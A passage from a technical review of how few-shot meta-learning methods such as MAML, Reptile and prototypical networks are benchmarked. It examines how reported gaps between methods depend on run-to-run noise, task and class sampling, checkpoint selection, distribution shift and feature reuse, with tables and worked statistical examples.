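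Different groups may copy the same poor settings, so agreement between them does not show that the baselines were well tuned. In *Meta-Dataset* (2019), first-order MAML trained on ImageNet scored 49.10% on birds and 66.42% on flowers with an inner step size of 0.01, and 63.61% and 81.74% with a step size of about 0.1. These gains of 14.5 and 15.3 points exceed every lead that Meta-RKHS-II has over first-order MAML in the two main tables. They may not carry over in full, because the tasks in *Meta-Dataset* differ from the 5-way tasks used here. The BOIL comparison is some evidence that MAML was not badly tuned on flowers, since the step size there was 0.5 and the accuracy hardly differed.

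Reptile may be more vulnerable to unsuitable training settings. *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques* (2023) varied the number of support images per class in training and then tested on 1-shot tasks, with Reptile using the full support set at each step. On mini-ImageNet, Reptile was unstable and improved slightly near ten images. On CUB, its accuracy rose with the number of images, up to the maximum of 25. Reptile's best settings therefore differ between datasets, and its last place on 1-shot flower tasks could partly come from settings that did not suit FC-100.

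## Whether measured differences between methods can be trusted

After FC-100 training, Reptile beat MAML by 1.98 points on 1-shot bird tasks and lost to it by 4.05 points on 1-shot flower tasks. Both gaps could change if the experiment were repeated with different initial weights or test images, and different test classes might favor another method. A published uncertainty usually covers only one of these sources of variation, and it is not always clear from the paper which one.

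### What the ± signs allow

Zhou and colleagues give the 1-shot bird accuracy as 31.58 ± 1.89 for MAML and 33.56 ± 1.40 for Reptile. Suppose the ± is a standard deviation over their three runs. Averaging three runs divides the variance by three, and the variances of two independent averages add up. The standard error of the gap, meaning its typical chance error, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.89^2+1.40^2}{3}}\approx 1.36 .$$

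The gap on birds is about 1.5 standard errors. On flowers, the spreads of 1.94 and 1.81 give a standard error of 1.53, so the gap is about 2.6 standard errors.

Researchers often accept a gap of two standard errors as real, because equally good methods would produce one that large only about 5% of the time. That rule assumes well-measured standard deviations. With three runs per method, the standard deviations are rough estimates, so the 5% threshold rises to about 2.8 standard errors. Neither gap is that large, though the flower gap comes close.

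The number after the ± may not be a standard deviation, however. Zhou and colleagues describe their results as "mean and variance over three independent runs", and the number has at least four plausible meanings. For each meaning, the table gives each gap in standard errors. The p-value is the probability that two equally good methods would differ by at least that much.

| Meaning of ± | CUB gap, standard errors | p-value | VGG Flowers gap, standard errors | p-value |
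|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over three runs | 1.46 | 0.22 | 2.64 | 0.06 |
| Variance over three runs | 1.89 | 0.13 | 3.62 | 0.02 |
| Standard error of the three-run average | 0.84 | 0.45 | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| 95% confidence interval over test tasks | 1.65 | 0.10 | 2.99 | 0.003 |

The gap on birds is inconclusive under every interpretation. A rank reversal requires both gaps to be real, so the evidence for this reversal is weak even if MAML is truly better on flowers.

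The ± values look like intervals over many test tasks, not standard deviations over three runs. Six standard deviations that each estimate the same quantity from three runs would typically vary by about half their average size. The six 1-shot values on FC-100's own test range only from 1.70 to 2.17, a variation of about 8%, and the values on birds and flowers vary by less than 20%, excluding Bayesian TAML. Intervals over many tasks would be this regular because they depend mainly on how many tasks and query images were used. If the ± values are such intervals, they leave out the variation from retraining the network.

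The choice of MAML and Reptile also matters, because they were the best and worst on 1-shot flower tasks among the six methods other than Meta-RKHS-II, which came first everywhere. Even if the six methods were equally good, their best and worst scores would differ by chance. If the spreads are standard deviations, the expected difference is about 2.5 points on flowers and 2.1 on birds. The observed differences were 4.05 and 2.54 points, so the bird scores differ hardly more than those of six equally good methods would.

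The bird and flower rankings of these six methods put 11 of the 15 pairs of methods in opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on 11 or more pairs about 14% of the time.

Meta-RKHS-II's large leads are much more reliable. Its 8.93-point lead over MAML on 1-shot flower tasks is 6.7 standard errors under the first reading and 3.9 under the harshest one, in which the ± is already a standard error. Both of its 5-shot leads after FC-100 training exceed six standard errors even under the harshest reading. The exception is its 2.23-point lead on 1-shot bird tasks, which is only 1.3 standard errors under that reading.

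### Intervals that treat the test images as fixed

Even a clearly labelled interval over tasks can mislead. Most few-shot papers draw T test tasks, record the accuracy on each, and report

$$\bar{A} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average accuracy and $\sigma_A$ is its standard deviation across tasks. The formula assumes independent tasks, but researchers draw them with replacement, so the same photograph can appear in many tasks. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, examined what this does to the interval.

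A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 query images per class uses 100 images, so 600 tasks use 60,000. The CUB test split in Lafargue and colleagues' experiment has 1,770 images, so each appears in about 34 tasks on average. Drawing more tasks narrows the confidence interval without adding new images. Lafargue and colleagues call this interval closed because it describes how the score would vary with other tasks from the same images. Readers usually want an open interval, which describes how the score would vary with new images from the same source.

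Computing open intervals with each image used at most once limits the CUB split to 17 tasks. The table gives the results for two ways of adapting DINO, a large pre-trained image network. Logistic regression trains only a linear classifier on DINO's features, while fine-tuning also updates the network.

| Target dataset | Test images | Adaptation | Closed interval (600 tasks) | Open interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
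| CUB | 1,770 | logistic regression | 92.06 ± 0.43 | 89.69 ± 4.03 |
| CUB | 1,770 | fine-tuning | 89.16 ± 0.52 | 87.47 ± 4.64 |
| VGG Flowers | 1,425 | logistic regression | 97.48 ± 0.26 | 97.58 ± 2.07 |
| VGG Flowers | 1,425 | fine-tuning | 97.13 ± 0.29 | 97.45 ± 1.98 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7.7 million | logistic regression | 74.54 ± 0.68 | 74.07 ± 0.38 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7.7 million | fine-tuning | 74.10 ± 0.70 | 73.61 ± 0.39 |

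On CUB, logistic regression clearly wins by 2.9 points when judged by the closed intervals, but the open intervals are about nine times as wide and overlap almost entirely. On Quickdraw, the open interval is narrower than the closed one because the dataset is large enough to supply far more than 600 separate tasks. Across the paper's nine datasets and four combinations of network and adaptation method, the open interval is on average about four times as wide as the closed one. The paper's text gives a ratio of 3.8 in the other direction, which must be a slip.

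Small target datasets therefore cause the most trouble, and the bird and flower datasets are both small. In the split that Zhou and colleagues used, the 50 test species have about 2,950 photographs in total. With one support image and 15 query images per class, that is enough for 36 tasks that share no images. A two-point gap between methods is hard to establish with so few tasks.

Open intervals account for the variation from new images but only partly for the variation from new classes. The 1,770 CUB images correspond to about 30 species, so 17 five-class tasks use each species nearly three times on average, and tasks that share a species are not independent.

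### Testing both methods on the same tasks

Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing both methods on the same tasks and analysing the difference in accuracy on each one. Some tasks are hard for every method, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}[A-B]=\mathrm{Var}[A]+\mathrm{Var}[B]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,B].$$

On a dataset of traffic signs, the task accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If the two variances are equal, pairing the results by task reduces the standard error of the gap to 57% of its unpaired size. If the intervals reported for Reptile and MAML are read as task intervals, the same correlation would increase the gaps between the two methods from 1.65 and 2.99 standard errors to about 2.9 and 5.2. Zhou and colleagues report no paired differences, so their tables could understate how reliably the two methods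 differ on those particular test images.

The results on traffic signs also conflict. Under the usual closed intervals, DINO with fine-tuning beat CLIP, another large pre-trained network, combined with a classifier that uses class averages, but the paired test favored CLIP. Pairing cannot change the sign of an average difference, so the two procedures must have used different tasks. Other results on the same dataset fit that explanation. With logistic regression, DINO led CLIP by 83.63% to 82.99% on tasks that reuse images, but trailed it by 75.58% to 77.02% on tasks that do not. CLIP's score fell by about 6 points and DINO's by about 8, so the sampling procedure changed both the difficulty of the tasks and which method won.

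### How much depends on the support images

A classifier's accuracy on a task also depends on which few images it learns from. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) measured how much this accuracy can vary in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*. They tested six methods, including MAML, prototypical networks and the ridge and SVM heads, on FC-100, CIFAR-FS and mini-ImageNet. For each task they set aside 400 candidate support images and 200 query images per class, then searched for the support sets that gave the lowest and highest accuracy.

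A 5-way 1-shot task with 400 candidate images per class has 400⁵, or about 10 trillion, possible support sets, so the search for one that gives low accuracy was greedy. It started with a random image from each class, tried all 400 candidates for the first class, kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy, and moved on to the next class. It made three passes through the five classes, which took 6,000 trials. In one CIFAR-FS task, changing the snail photograph lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 53.8%, and then changing the red pepper photograph lowered it to 37%. After one pass through all five classes, accuracy was 2.9%, far below the 20% expected from guessing.

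On FC-100 the ranges were as follows.

| Method | 1-shot: worst / average / best | 5-shot: worst / average / best |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 7.32 / 31.89 / 50.13 | 7.51 / 43.58 / 61.64 |
| Prototypical networks | 5.25 / 37.21 / 59.75 | 5.57 / 50.49 / 70.31 |
| Ridge head (MetaOptNet) | 5.44 / 39.13 / 61.28 | 5.97 / 53.20 / 72.65 |
| SVM head (MetaOptNet) | 5.29 / 38.19 / 60.14 | 5.75 / 54.45 / 74.01 |

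The average accuracies come from random support sets, but on the worst support sets all four methods score far below chance, and using five images per class barely helps. With ten images per class, worst-case accuracy is still only 8% to 12% on FC-100, compared with 17% to 32% on CIFAR-FS. Agarwal and colleagues found no consistent difference between methods that adapt the whole network and those that adapt only the final classifier.

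The images are ordinary, unaltered photographs, and most look representative of their class. But the worst cases come from a deliberate search, and a random draw would almost never be as bad. The search also picks images by the classifier's accuracy on the same query images used for the final score, which must exaggerate both extremes somewhat.

For comparisons between methods, the variation between ordinary random tasks matters more. Agarwal and colleagues give MAML's average 1-shot accuracy on FC-100 as 31.89 ± 6.75 and that of prototypical networks as 37.21 ± 0.50. The ± values are in the same column but differ thirteenfold, which is unlikely unless they measure different things. The larger is about the size expected of a standard deviation across tasks, and the smaller about the size expected of a confidence interval for the average.

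If 6.75 points is the standard deviation across tasks, Reptile's two-point lead on birds is small compared with the variation between tasks. If both methods vary this much and their task accuracies correlate at 0.675, as on the traffic signs, the difference between them on a single task has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. A true average lead of 1.98 points would then make Reptile the more accurate method on about 64% of tasks. Someone with a single set of labelled bird photographs might gain more from choosing better photographs than from choosing the better method.

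### Which classes end up in the test

Setlur and colleagues measured how the choice of test classes affects a comparison between two trained networks, one using class averages and one using the ridge head. The networks' true accuracies on a large pool of ImageNet classes differed by 0.5 points. They drew 20 test classes from the pool at random, as a benchmark designer might, compared the networks on 20,000 tasks from those classes, and repeated this 100 times. With so many tasks per draw, almost all the variation between draws comes from the classes.

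They counted how often the worse network won, and how often the better network's lead came out more than 0.5 points too large.

| True lead | Training classes | Test classes | Pool of classes | Worse network wins | Lead exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 | 20 | 120 | 15% | 25% |
| 0.5 points | 64 | 20 | 552 | 20% | 24% |
| 1 point | 64 | 20 | 552 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.5 points | 351 | 20 | 552 | 9% | 15% |
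| 0.5 points | 64 | 160 | 552 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.5 points | 351 | 160 | 552 | 0% | 1% |

For comparison, a similar test repeatedly drew 100 random test images per class for two ordinary image classifiers with a true difference of 0.5 points. The worse classifier scored higher in 3% of the draws.

FC-100, CIFAR-FS and mini-ImageNet each have 20 test classes, so a half-point lead on any of them is weak evidence that a method will do better on other classes. Setlur and colleagues point out that the improvements claimed for new methods are sometimes smaller than one point. They recommend using more classes. With 160 test classes the worse network never scored higher, and more training classes also made the comparison more reliable.

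The flip rates give an estimate of the class noise. If a 0.5-point lead reverses in 15% to 20% of draws, and a 1-point lead in 10%, the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points over different sets of 20 classes. That is large compared with the 1.2 points that separate five of the methods on FC-100's own 1-shot test, but small compared with the 4.05 points between MAML and Reptile on flowers.

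However, that comparison probably makes the flower result look better than it is. The flower test has 15 classes rather than 20, and class averages and ridge regression are more alike than most pairs of methods, so their accuracies probably rise and fall together. A single network's score varied much more than the gap did. Its standard deviation over random sets of 20 classes was 2.5 points with the smaller pool and 3.1 with the larger one.

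### Which version of the network enters the test

Researchers usually save a snapshot of the network after each pass through the training tasks, then test the one with the best accuracy on the validation classes. This works when validation tasks resemble test tasks. Few-shot benchmarks use different classes for validation and testing, so Setlur and colleagues checked whether good validation accuracy still predicts good test accuracy.

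Choosing a training snapshot by its accuracy on validation classes worked poorly on FC-100. The chosen snapshot scored below the best available one by 1.1 points for the SVM head, 1.2 for the ridge head, 0.7 for prototypical networks and 0.9 for first-order MAML. The best possible scores of different methods often lie within 1.5 points of each other, so the choice of snapshot alone can decide how the methods rank. In one mini-ImageNet run with prototypical networks, test accuracy started falling after epoch 30 while validation accuracy mostly kept rising or held steady. From then on, the rank correlation between the snapshots' validation and test accuracy was −0.12.

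An alternative is to pick the snapshot with the best accuracy on new images of the training classes. Neither rule won consistently.

| Snapshot chosen by | Prototypical networks, tieredImageNet | SVM head, CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the training classes | 80.45 | 80.49 |
| Validation classes | 80.05 | 82.65 |
| Test classes (best possible) | 80.45 | 82.79 |

TieredImageNet is a larger benchmark with 351 training classes. Using the training classes picked the best snapshot there, but cost 2.3 points on CIFAR-FS.

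Choosing a snapshot is harder still when the target is a different dataset, and it is unclear where Zhou and colleagues got their validation classes. If the classes came from FC-100, the snapshot that scored best on small pictures of mammals and other animals may have been a poor choice for birds, and more so for some methods than for others. If they came from CUB and VGG Flowers, the snapshot was chosen with some knowledge of the target, so the accuracies somewhat overstate performance on an unfamiliar dataset.

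### Rankings with and without distribution shift

More runs, images and classes would reduce these kinds of noise, but a perfectly measured ranking of methods on one kind of test can be wrong for another. Setlur and colleagues found this even when the dataset stayed the same.

In an appendix, they prove that benchmarks with separate training and test classes are already out-of-distribution. Suppose a single distribution over a pool of L classes produced both the training and the test tasks, and each class appeared at least half as often as under uniform sampling. With five classes per task, about 2.4L training tasks and as many test tasks would then share at least one class with more than 99% probability. For the 100 classes of mini-ImageNet, that is 240 tasks of each kind, but meta-training uses around a million.

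The only way to avoid this is to use a pool so large that tasks rarely repeat a class. Under the same assumption, if the pool has at least five classes for every training task, the probability that 100,000 training tasks contain fewer than 1,000 different classes is below one in 20,000, whereas mini-ImageNet has only 64 training classes.

To see what happens without a shift, they built tests whose training and test tasks come from the same distribution. One uses handwriting from about 3,500 people. Each person is a task, and the people are split at random into training and test tasks. Another uses photographs of shoes with labelled attributes, such as a buckle or a high heel. Each task uses two attributes, and the classifier must separate the shoes that have both from the rest. They drew 1,000 or 50 training tasks and 25,000 test tasks from the same 36 attributes. In a shifted version, the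 test tasks use 30 other attributes.

The table gives 5-shot accuracies. The mini-ImageNet tasks have five classes and the shoe tasks have two, so chance accuracy on the shoe tasks is 50%. The uncertainties are below 0.2 percentage points.

| Method | Shoes, no shift, 1,000 training tasks | Shoes, no shift, 50 training tasks | Shoes, new attributes | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 86.58 | 77.67 | 74.67 | 76.22 |
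| Ridge head | 85.56 | 74.75 | 73.50 | 77.20 |
| SVM head | 85.12 | 74.06 | 72.84 | 77.72 |
| First-order MAML | 80.14 | 69.85 | 68.12 | 75.96 |

The ranking of class averages, ridge regression and the SVM on shoes is reversed on mini-ImageNet. With 50 training tasks, class averages beat the SVM by 3.6 points on shoes but lose to it by 1.5 points on mini-ImageNet. On the handwriting test, class averages and ridge regression tie at 94.7%, and the SVM is half a point behind.

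Distribution shift alone cannot explain the reversal, because the shoe test with new attributes is also shifted and ranks the methods in the same order as the unshifted test. Shoes and mini-ImageNet also differ in subject matter and in the number of classes per task. For a fairer comparison, Setlur and colleagues held the benchmark fixed. They tested networks trained on mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS, FC-100 and tieredImageNet on new tasks from the training classes, using images the networks had never seen. They found about 700 unused ImageNet photographs per class for mini-ImageNet and held back about a fifth of each training class for the other benchmarks.

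On these tests, the four methods ranked in the same order as on the unshifted shoe tests for all four benchmarks, so the ranking without shift was consistent across six tests. When the same networks were tested on the usual classes, which do involve a shift, the order often changed and varied from benchmark to benchmark.

They also built intermediate cases, in which each class of a task comes from the test classes with probability λ and otherwise from the training classes. At λ = 0 there is no shift, and at λ = 1 the task is an ordinary benchmark task. Every method lost accuracy as λ rose. On mini-ImageNet, the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same as at λ = 0 until about λ = 0.2, then changed. Most pairs of methods switched order at most once. A method that outperforms another under a mild shift can therefore do worse under a strong one, and nobody can measure the strength of the shift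 without access to test tasks.

Training choices also involved a trade-off between training and test classes. A higher learning rate for first-order MAML on FC-100 improved accuracy on the training classes and reduced it on the test classes. Training prototypical networks with more classes per task, as Snell and colleagues recommend, helped on the test classes and hurt on the training classes. Reusing a fixed set of support images for each class throughout training had the same effect. Tuning a method on a benchmark's test classes therefore tunes it for one kind of shift.

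### When the support and query images differ

In all the tests so far, the support and query images of a task come from the same collection. In the bird tests of the FC-100 experiment, for example, both the labelled examples and the test images are CUB photographs. In practice, someone might label photographs taken by one camera and then apply the classifier for months while the lighting changes or the camera deteriorates. Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021) call this support-query shift in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*. The support and query images show the same classes but come from different distributions.

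Three datasets were built to test classifiers on query images that differ systematically from the support images. Two apply artificial distortions, such as noise or altered contrast, to CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, with one distortion for the support images and another for the query images. None of the distortions used in testing appear in training. Like FC-100, the CIFAR-100 version keeps all classes from a superclass in the same split. The third dataset contains handwritten characters, with the support characters from one writer and the query characters from another.

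The shift undermines the assumption behind class averages, that images of one class lie close together in feature space. In an invented example with one feature, the support image has the value 0 for class A and 2 for class B. The distortion adds 5 to every query image, so two A images have the values 5 and 5.2 and two B images have 7 and 7.2. All four are closer to 2 than to 0, so the rule assigns them to B.

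Bennequin and colleagues propose a repair that uses optimal transport to assign each support vector a share of the query vectors, making the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. It then replaces each support vector with the average of its share. In the example, the support vector at 0 gets the queries at 5 and 5.2, and the one at 2 gets those at 7 and 7.2. The new class averages are 5.1 and 7.1, and the rule classifies every query correctly. The method needs all the query images at once, though not their labels. It also relies on the shift preserving the layout of the classes, and unequal numbers of query images per class could spoil the assignment.

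The table gives their 5-way accuracies, with uncertainties of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The support and query images have different distortions in every row except the last.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 1-shot | CIFAR-100, 5-shot | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 30.02 | 42.77 | 36.37 | 47.58 |
| Matching Networks | 30.71 | 41.15 | 35.26 | 44.75 |
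| Transductive Propagation Network | 34.15 | 47.39 | 24.10 | 27.24 |
| Transductive fine-tuning | 28.91 | 37.28 | 39.02 | 51.27 |
| Transported prototypes | 34.00 | 49.71 | 40.49 | 59.85 |
| Transported prototypes, same distortion on both sides | 85.67 | 88.52 | 64.27 | 75.22 |

A transductive method uses the unlabelled query images together. The Transductive Propagation Network spreads labels from support images to similar query images, and transductive fine-tuning trains the network to make confident predictions on the query set.

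The ranking of these two methods reverses between datasets, by margins far too large for noise in the scores to explain. The propagation network leads by 5 and 10 points on distorted CIFAR-100 and trails by 15 and 24 points on distorted mini-ImageNet. The images are not the only possible cause, because the two experiments also used different backbones, a four-layer network for CIFAR-100 and an 18-layer one for mini-ImageNet.

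The last row shows the drop in accuracy caused by the support-query shift. On mini-ImageNet the drop is 24 points with one support image per class and 15 with five. On CIFAR-100 the 1-shot drop appears to be 52 points, but the unshifted accuracy of 85.67% is hard to believe. FC-100 uses the same photographs with a similar split, and the best 1-shot accuracy any method reached there was about 41%. Access to the whole query set helps, but probably not by that much, so the mini-ImageNet figures are the better guide.

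Part of the lost accuracy can be recovered without transport. Batch normalisation that rescales features across the whole set of query images raised the 5-shot accuracy of plain prototypical networks from 42.77% to 48.00% on CIFAR-100, and from 47.58% to 53.71% on mini-ImageNet. If only one of two compared methods normalises this way, the comparison would therefore show a gap of five or six points unrelated to their adaptation rules.

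## Why the gap between two methods changes with the target dataset

Some changes in the gap between methods are too large to be noise. After FC-100 training, Meta-RKHS-II leads MAML by 4.77 points on 1-shot bird tasks and by 8.93 points on 1-shot flower tasks. Part of such a difference can come from the percentage scale, because the same improvement in the features adds more points at some accuracies than at others. This can change the size of a gap but not which method leads. The rest of the difference depends on how much of the network each method changes when it adapts, and on the target dataset's classes and images.

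### The accuracy scale

A better method gains few points over a worse one when the task is so hard that both do little better than guessing, or so easy that both are almost always right. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019) analyses prototypical networks with a model that can make this precise. The model assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and that all classes have the same spread. The version below also assumes that the spread is the same in every direction.

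Take two classes, a and b, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of D feature dimensions and centres s apart. The classifier averages k support images per class to get $c_a$ and $c_b$, then assigns a query x to the closer one. For a query from class a, it is right when

$$\alpha = \lVert x - c_b\rVert^2 - \lVert x - c_a\rVert^2 > 0 .$$

1. Write δ for the vector between the two centres, ε for the query's deviation from its own centre, and $\eta_a$, $\eta_b$ for the errors in the two averages. Each component of ε has variance 1, and each component of an average's error has variance 1/k.
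2. Expanding the squares gives $\alpha = s^2 + 2\delta\cdot(\varepsilon-\eta_b) + 2\varepsilon\cdot(\eta_a-\eta_b) + \lVert\eta_b\rVert^2 - \lVert\eta_a\rVert^2$.
3. The random terms cancel on average, so the mean of α is s².
4. Their variances are 4s²(1 + 1/k), 8D/k and 4D/k², and they are uncorrelated, so the variances add up.
5. With many dimensions, α is close to normally distributed. The probability that it is positive is then

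$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{2\sqrt{s^2(1+1/k) + 2D/k + D/k^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With unlimited support images, the formula becomes Φ(s/2), the best accuracy any classifier could reach on these two classes. With few images, the D terms dominate, because every dimension adds error to the averages whether or not it helps separate the classes.

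Suppose method B separates the classes 20% better than method A. The table gives their accuracies for D = 100 on three target datasets, ordered from hardest to easiest.

| Separation s, A and B | 1-shot, A | 1-shot, B | Gap | 5-shot, A | 5-shot, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3.6 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 4 | 72.8 | 79.9 | 7 |
| 6 and 7.2 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 8 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 2 |
| 12 and 14.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | under 0.1 |

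B has the same relative advantage on every target, but its 1-shot lead ranges from 0.1 to 8 points. Adding support images widens the gap on the hardest target and narrows it on the middle one. B always stays ahead because accuracy rises with s when D and k are fixed.

These numbers are illustrative, and real accuracies will not follow them closely. Cao and colleagues proved only a lower bound on accuracy, and it is loose. At s = 6 with one support image, their bound on the variance of α, combined with Chebyshev's inequality, guarantees 26% accuracy, which is worse than a coin toss. Real features also break the equal-spread assumption. *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) derives another bound that depends on how much the lengths of the feature vectors vary. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026)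 reports that the accuracy of class averages depends on a sparse code aligned with the class centres in vision, audio and language models. D is therefore better read as the number of dimensions that add noise than as the size of the feature vector.

### Does the scale explain the wider gap on flowers?

A common correction for the scale is to compare log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p. In log-odds, Meta-RKHS-II's 1-shot lead over MAML after FC-100 training is about 0.21 on birds and 0.36 on flowers. The lead is still larger on flowers, which suggests that the scale is not the only cause.

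However, that correction is not reliable. In the two-class model, the same 20% advantage produces a log-odds gap of 0.17 at s = 3 and 0.67 at s = 6. A model with five equally spaced classes, again with D = 100, allows a more direct comparison. In that model, MAML's and Meta-RKHS-II's scores correspond to separations of about 3.4 and 4.0 on birds, and about 5.4 and 6.1 on flowers. Meta-RKHS-II's relative advantage is therefore about 17% on birds and 14% on flowers, so under this model the scale alone could account for the wider gap on flowers.

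The networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on mini-ImageNet give better evidence that other causes matter. MAML's 1-shot scores on both targets were within three points of its scores after FC-100 training, so its position on the scale had hardly changed. But Meta-RKHS-II now led it by 11.13 points on birds and 7.82 on flowers, making the gap larger on birds. A fixed relative advantage and a change of scale cannot produce these gaps.

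### How the number of support images can reverse a ranking

In the two-class model, the ranking of two methods can reverse when they differ in both D and s. For example, one backbone might separate the classes by 4 but spread noise over 50 dimensions, while another separates them by 3 with noise in only 10.

| Backbone | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| s = 4, D = 50 | 72.3 | 89.4 |
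| s = 3, D = 10 | 74.2 | 87.6 |

With one support image per class, the backbone whose features cluster more tightly within each class is more accurate because its class averages are less noisy. Averaging five images removes much of that noise, so the backbone that separates the classes better becomes more accurate.

Cao and colleagues argue that training pushes real networks towards this trade-off. In their bound, training with few support images mostly rewards reducing the spread within classes, while training with many rewards moving the class centres apart. They also hypothesise that the best features for 1-shot tasks use fewer dimensions than those for 10-shot tasks. When they tested prototypical networks on 1-shot tasks, one trained on 10-shot tasks scored 9 points lower than one trained on 1-shot tasks.

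Their remedy is a linear transformation of the features, computed once from the training classes. It keeps the directions in which class centres differ most relative to the spread within classes. This helps when the number of support images changes, but it could hurt on a new dataset, since the discarded directions might include those that separate bird species.

### Reused features

MAML can change every layer during adaptation, but it may not make use of this ability. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) distinguishes two explanations for MAML's success. Either the starting weights let the features change quickly for each task, or the features are already good and only the head, the final classifying layer, needs to change. The head has to adapt in both cases because the class numbers are random in each task.

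"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained MAML as usual on mini-ImageNet and then froze layers during test-time adaptation. Accuracy was 46.9% on 1-shot tasks and 63.1% on 5-shot tasks with nothing frozen, and 46.3% and 61.0% with all four convolutional layers frozen. The paper also compared each layer's output before and after adaptation, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5.

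ANIL (almost no inner loop) removes the backbone from the inner loop in training too. The accuracies are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 93.7 | 96.4 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| ANIL | 96.2 | 98.0 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| ANIL, no head at test time | 96.7 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

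The method in the last row takes no gradient steps at test time. It compares a query's features with those of the support images and gives more weight to the more similar ones. It did as well as MAML.

Feature quality greatly affected accuracy. With the same comparison rule, features from an untrained network reached 32.9% on 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, while MAML's features reached 48.4%.

Raghu and colleagues conclude that feature reuse explains MAML's results on these benchmarks. Their image tests covered only Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, with each model trained and tested on the same dataset, and they named other datasets as a future direction. Feature change may also have some effect, since freezing the backbone lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, though by only 0.6 on 1-shot tasks.

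### When the head is not enough

An invented example shows why reusing a backbone can fail on a new target. Suppose two numbers describe each image, a bird's overall shape and its wing marking. The backbone computes one feature, f = w₁ · shape + w₂ · marking. Training on ordinary objects has set (w₁, w₂) to (1, 0), so f depends only on shape. The head multiplies f by 1.

The target task has two species of the same shape. The support image of species A is (1, 1) with label +1, and that of species B is (1, −1) with label −1. Both images have f = 1, so any head applied to f gives both species the same output. Adapting the head alone therefore can't do better than chance.

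Updating the backbone does work. With squared error (halved) and a step size of 0.25, adaptation proceeds as follows.

| Steps taken | Backbone weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | −0.5 |

After two steps, the signs are right for both species, because the backbone has started to use the marking.

With only one support image per species, it can still learn to rely on the background. If a third number describes the background, and it is 1 in A's photograph and −1 in B's, the first step gives marking and background the same weight, 0.5. A new photograph of A with background −1 and a new photograph of B with background 1 then both get an output of 0.5. With several support images on varied backgrounds, the background's contributions to the gradient would tend to cancel, while the marking's would add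 up.

Reusing the backbone's features is enough when they already separate the target dataset's classes, as they often do for broad categories. When the features don't capture the differences between those classes, the backbone has to be adapted, which requires enough support images to adapt it correctly.

### Adapting the backbone instead of the head

*BOIL* tests the opposite of ANIL by freezing the head during adaptation, so the features have to move towards fixed class directions. When images were classified by class averages of unadapted features, a network trained this way on mini-ImageNet scored 32.03% on 5-shot tasks from the same dataset, against 64.61% for MAML. After one adaptation step, BOIL's features also reached 64.61%, while MAML's stayed almost the same at 64.47%. The change in BOIL's features was concentrated in the last convolutional layer.

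The paper also compares the three methods when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another, using Stanford Cars, a fine-grained dataset of car models, as a source and as a target. It uses two settings. One has 64 filters per layer and takes a single inner step of size 0.5. The other copies the original MAML setup, with 32 filters per layer and ten inner steps of size 0.01 at test time. The table gives 5-shot accuracies.

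| Source → target | MAML, one large step | ANIL, one large step | BOIL, one large step | MAML, ten small steps | ANIL, ten small steps | BOIL, ten small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet → own test | 61.75 | 63.04 | 66.45 | 64.83 | 62.59 | 64.40 |
| mini-ImageNet → Cars | 44.56 | 46.55 | 50.64 | 48.25 | 45.44 | 48.39 |
| Cars → own test | 53.23 | 61.95 | 75.18 | 69.27 | 62.67 | 68.56 |
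| Cars → mini-ImageNet | 30.64 | 35.38 | 44.51 | 43.52 | 36.89 | 43.34 |
| Cars → CUB | 32.18 | 37.99 | 45.91 | 45.12 | 40.38 | 46.32 |

With one large step, BOIL beats MAML by 5 to 22 points, and the BOIL paper concludes that changing the features is critical for unfamiliar targets. A later paper, *Meta-ticket* (2022), takes the same results as a sign that MAML's feature reuse may be suboptimal on new datasets.

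The results in the right half of the table weaken that conclusion. With ten small steps, MAML and BOIL are within 1.2 points of each other in every row, so MAML's weakness in the left half seems to come mostly from the settings. The paper's one-step results also support this. MAML trained on mini-ImageNet scored 44.56% on 5-shot car tasks, but its unadapted features scored 47.66% when classified by class averages, so its inner loop lowered accuracy. BOIL's biggest lead over MAML, 22 points, came when both were trained and tested on Cars, with no change of dataset.

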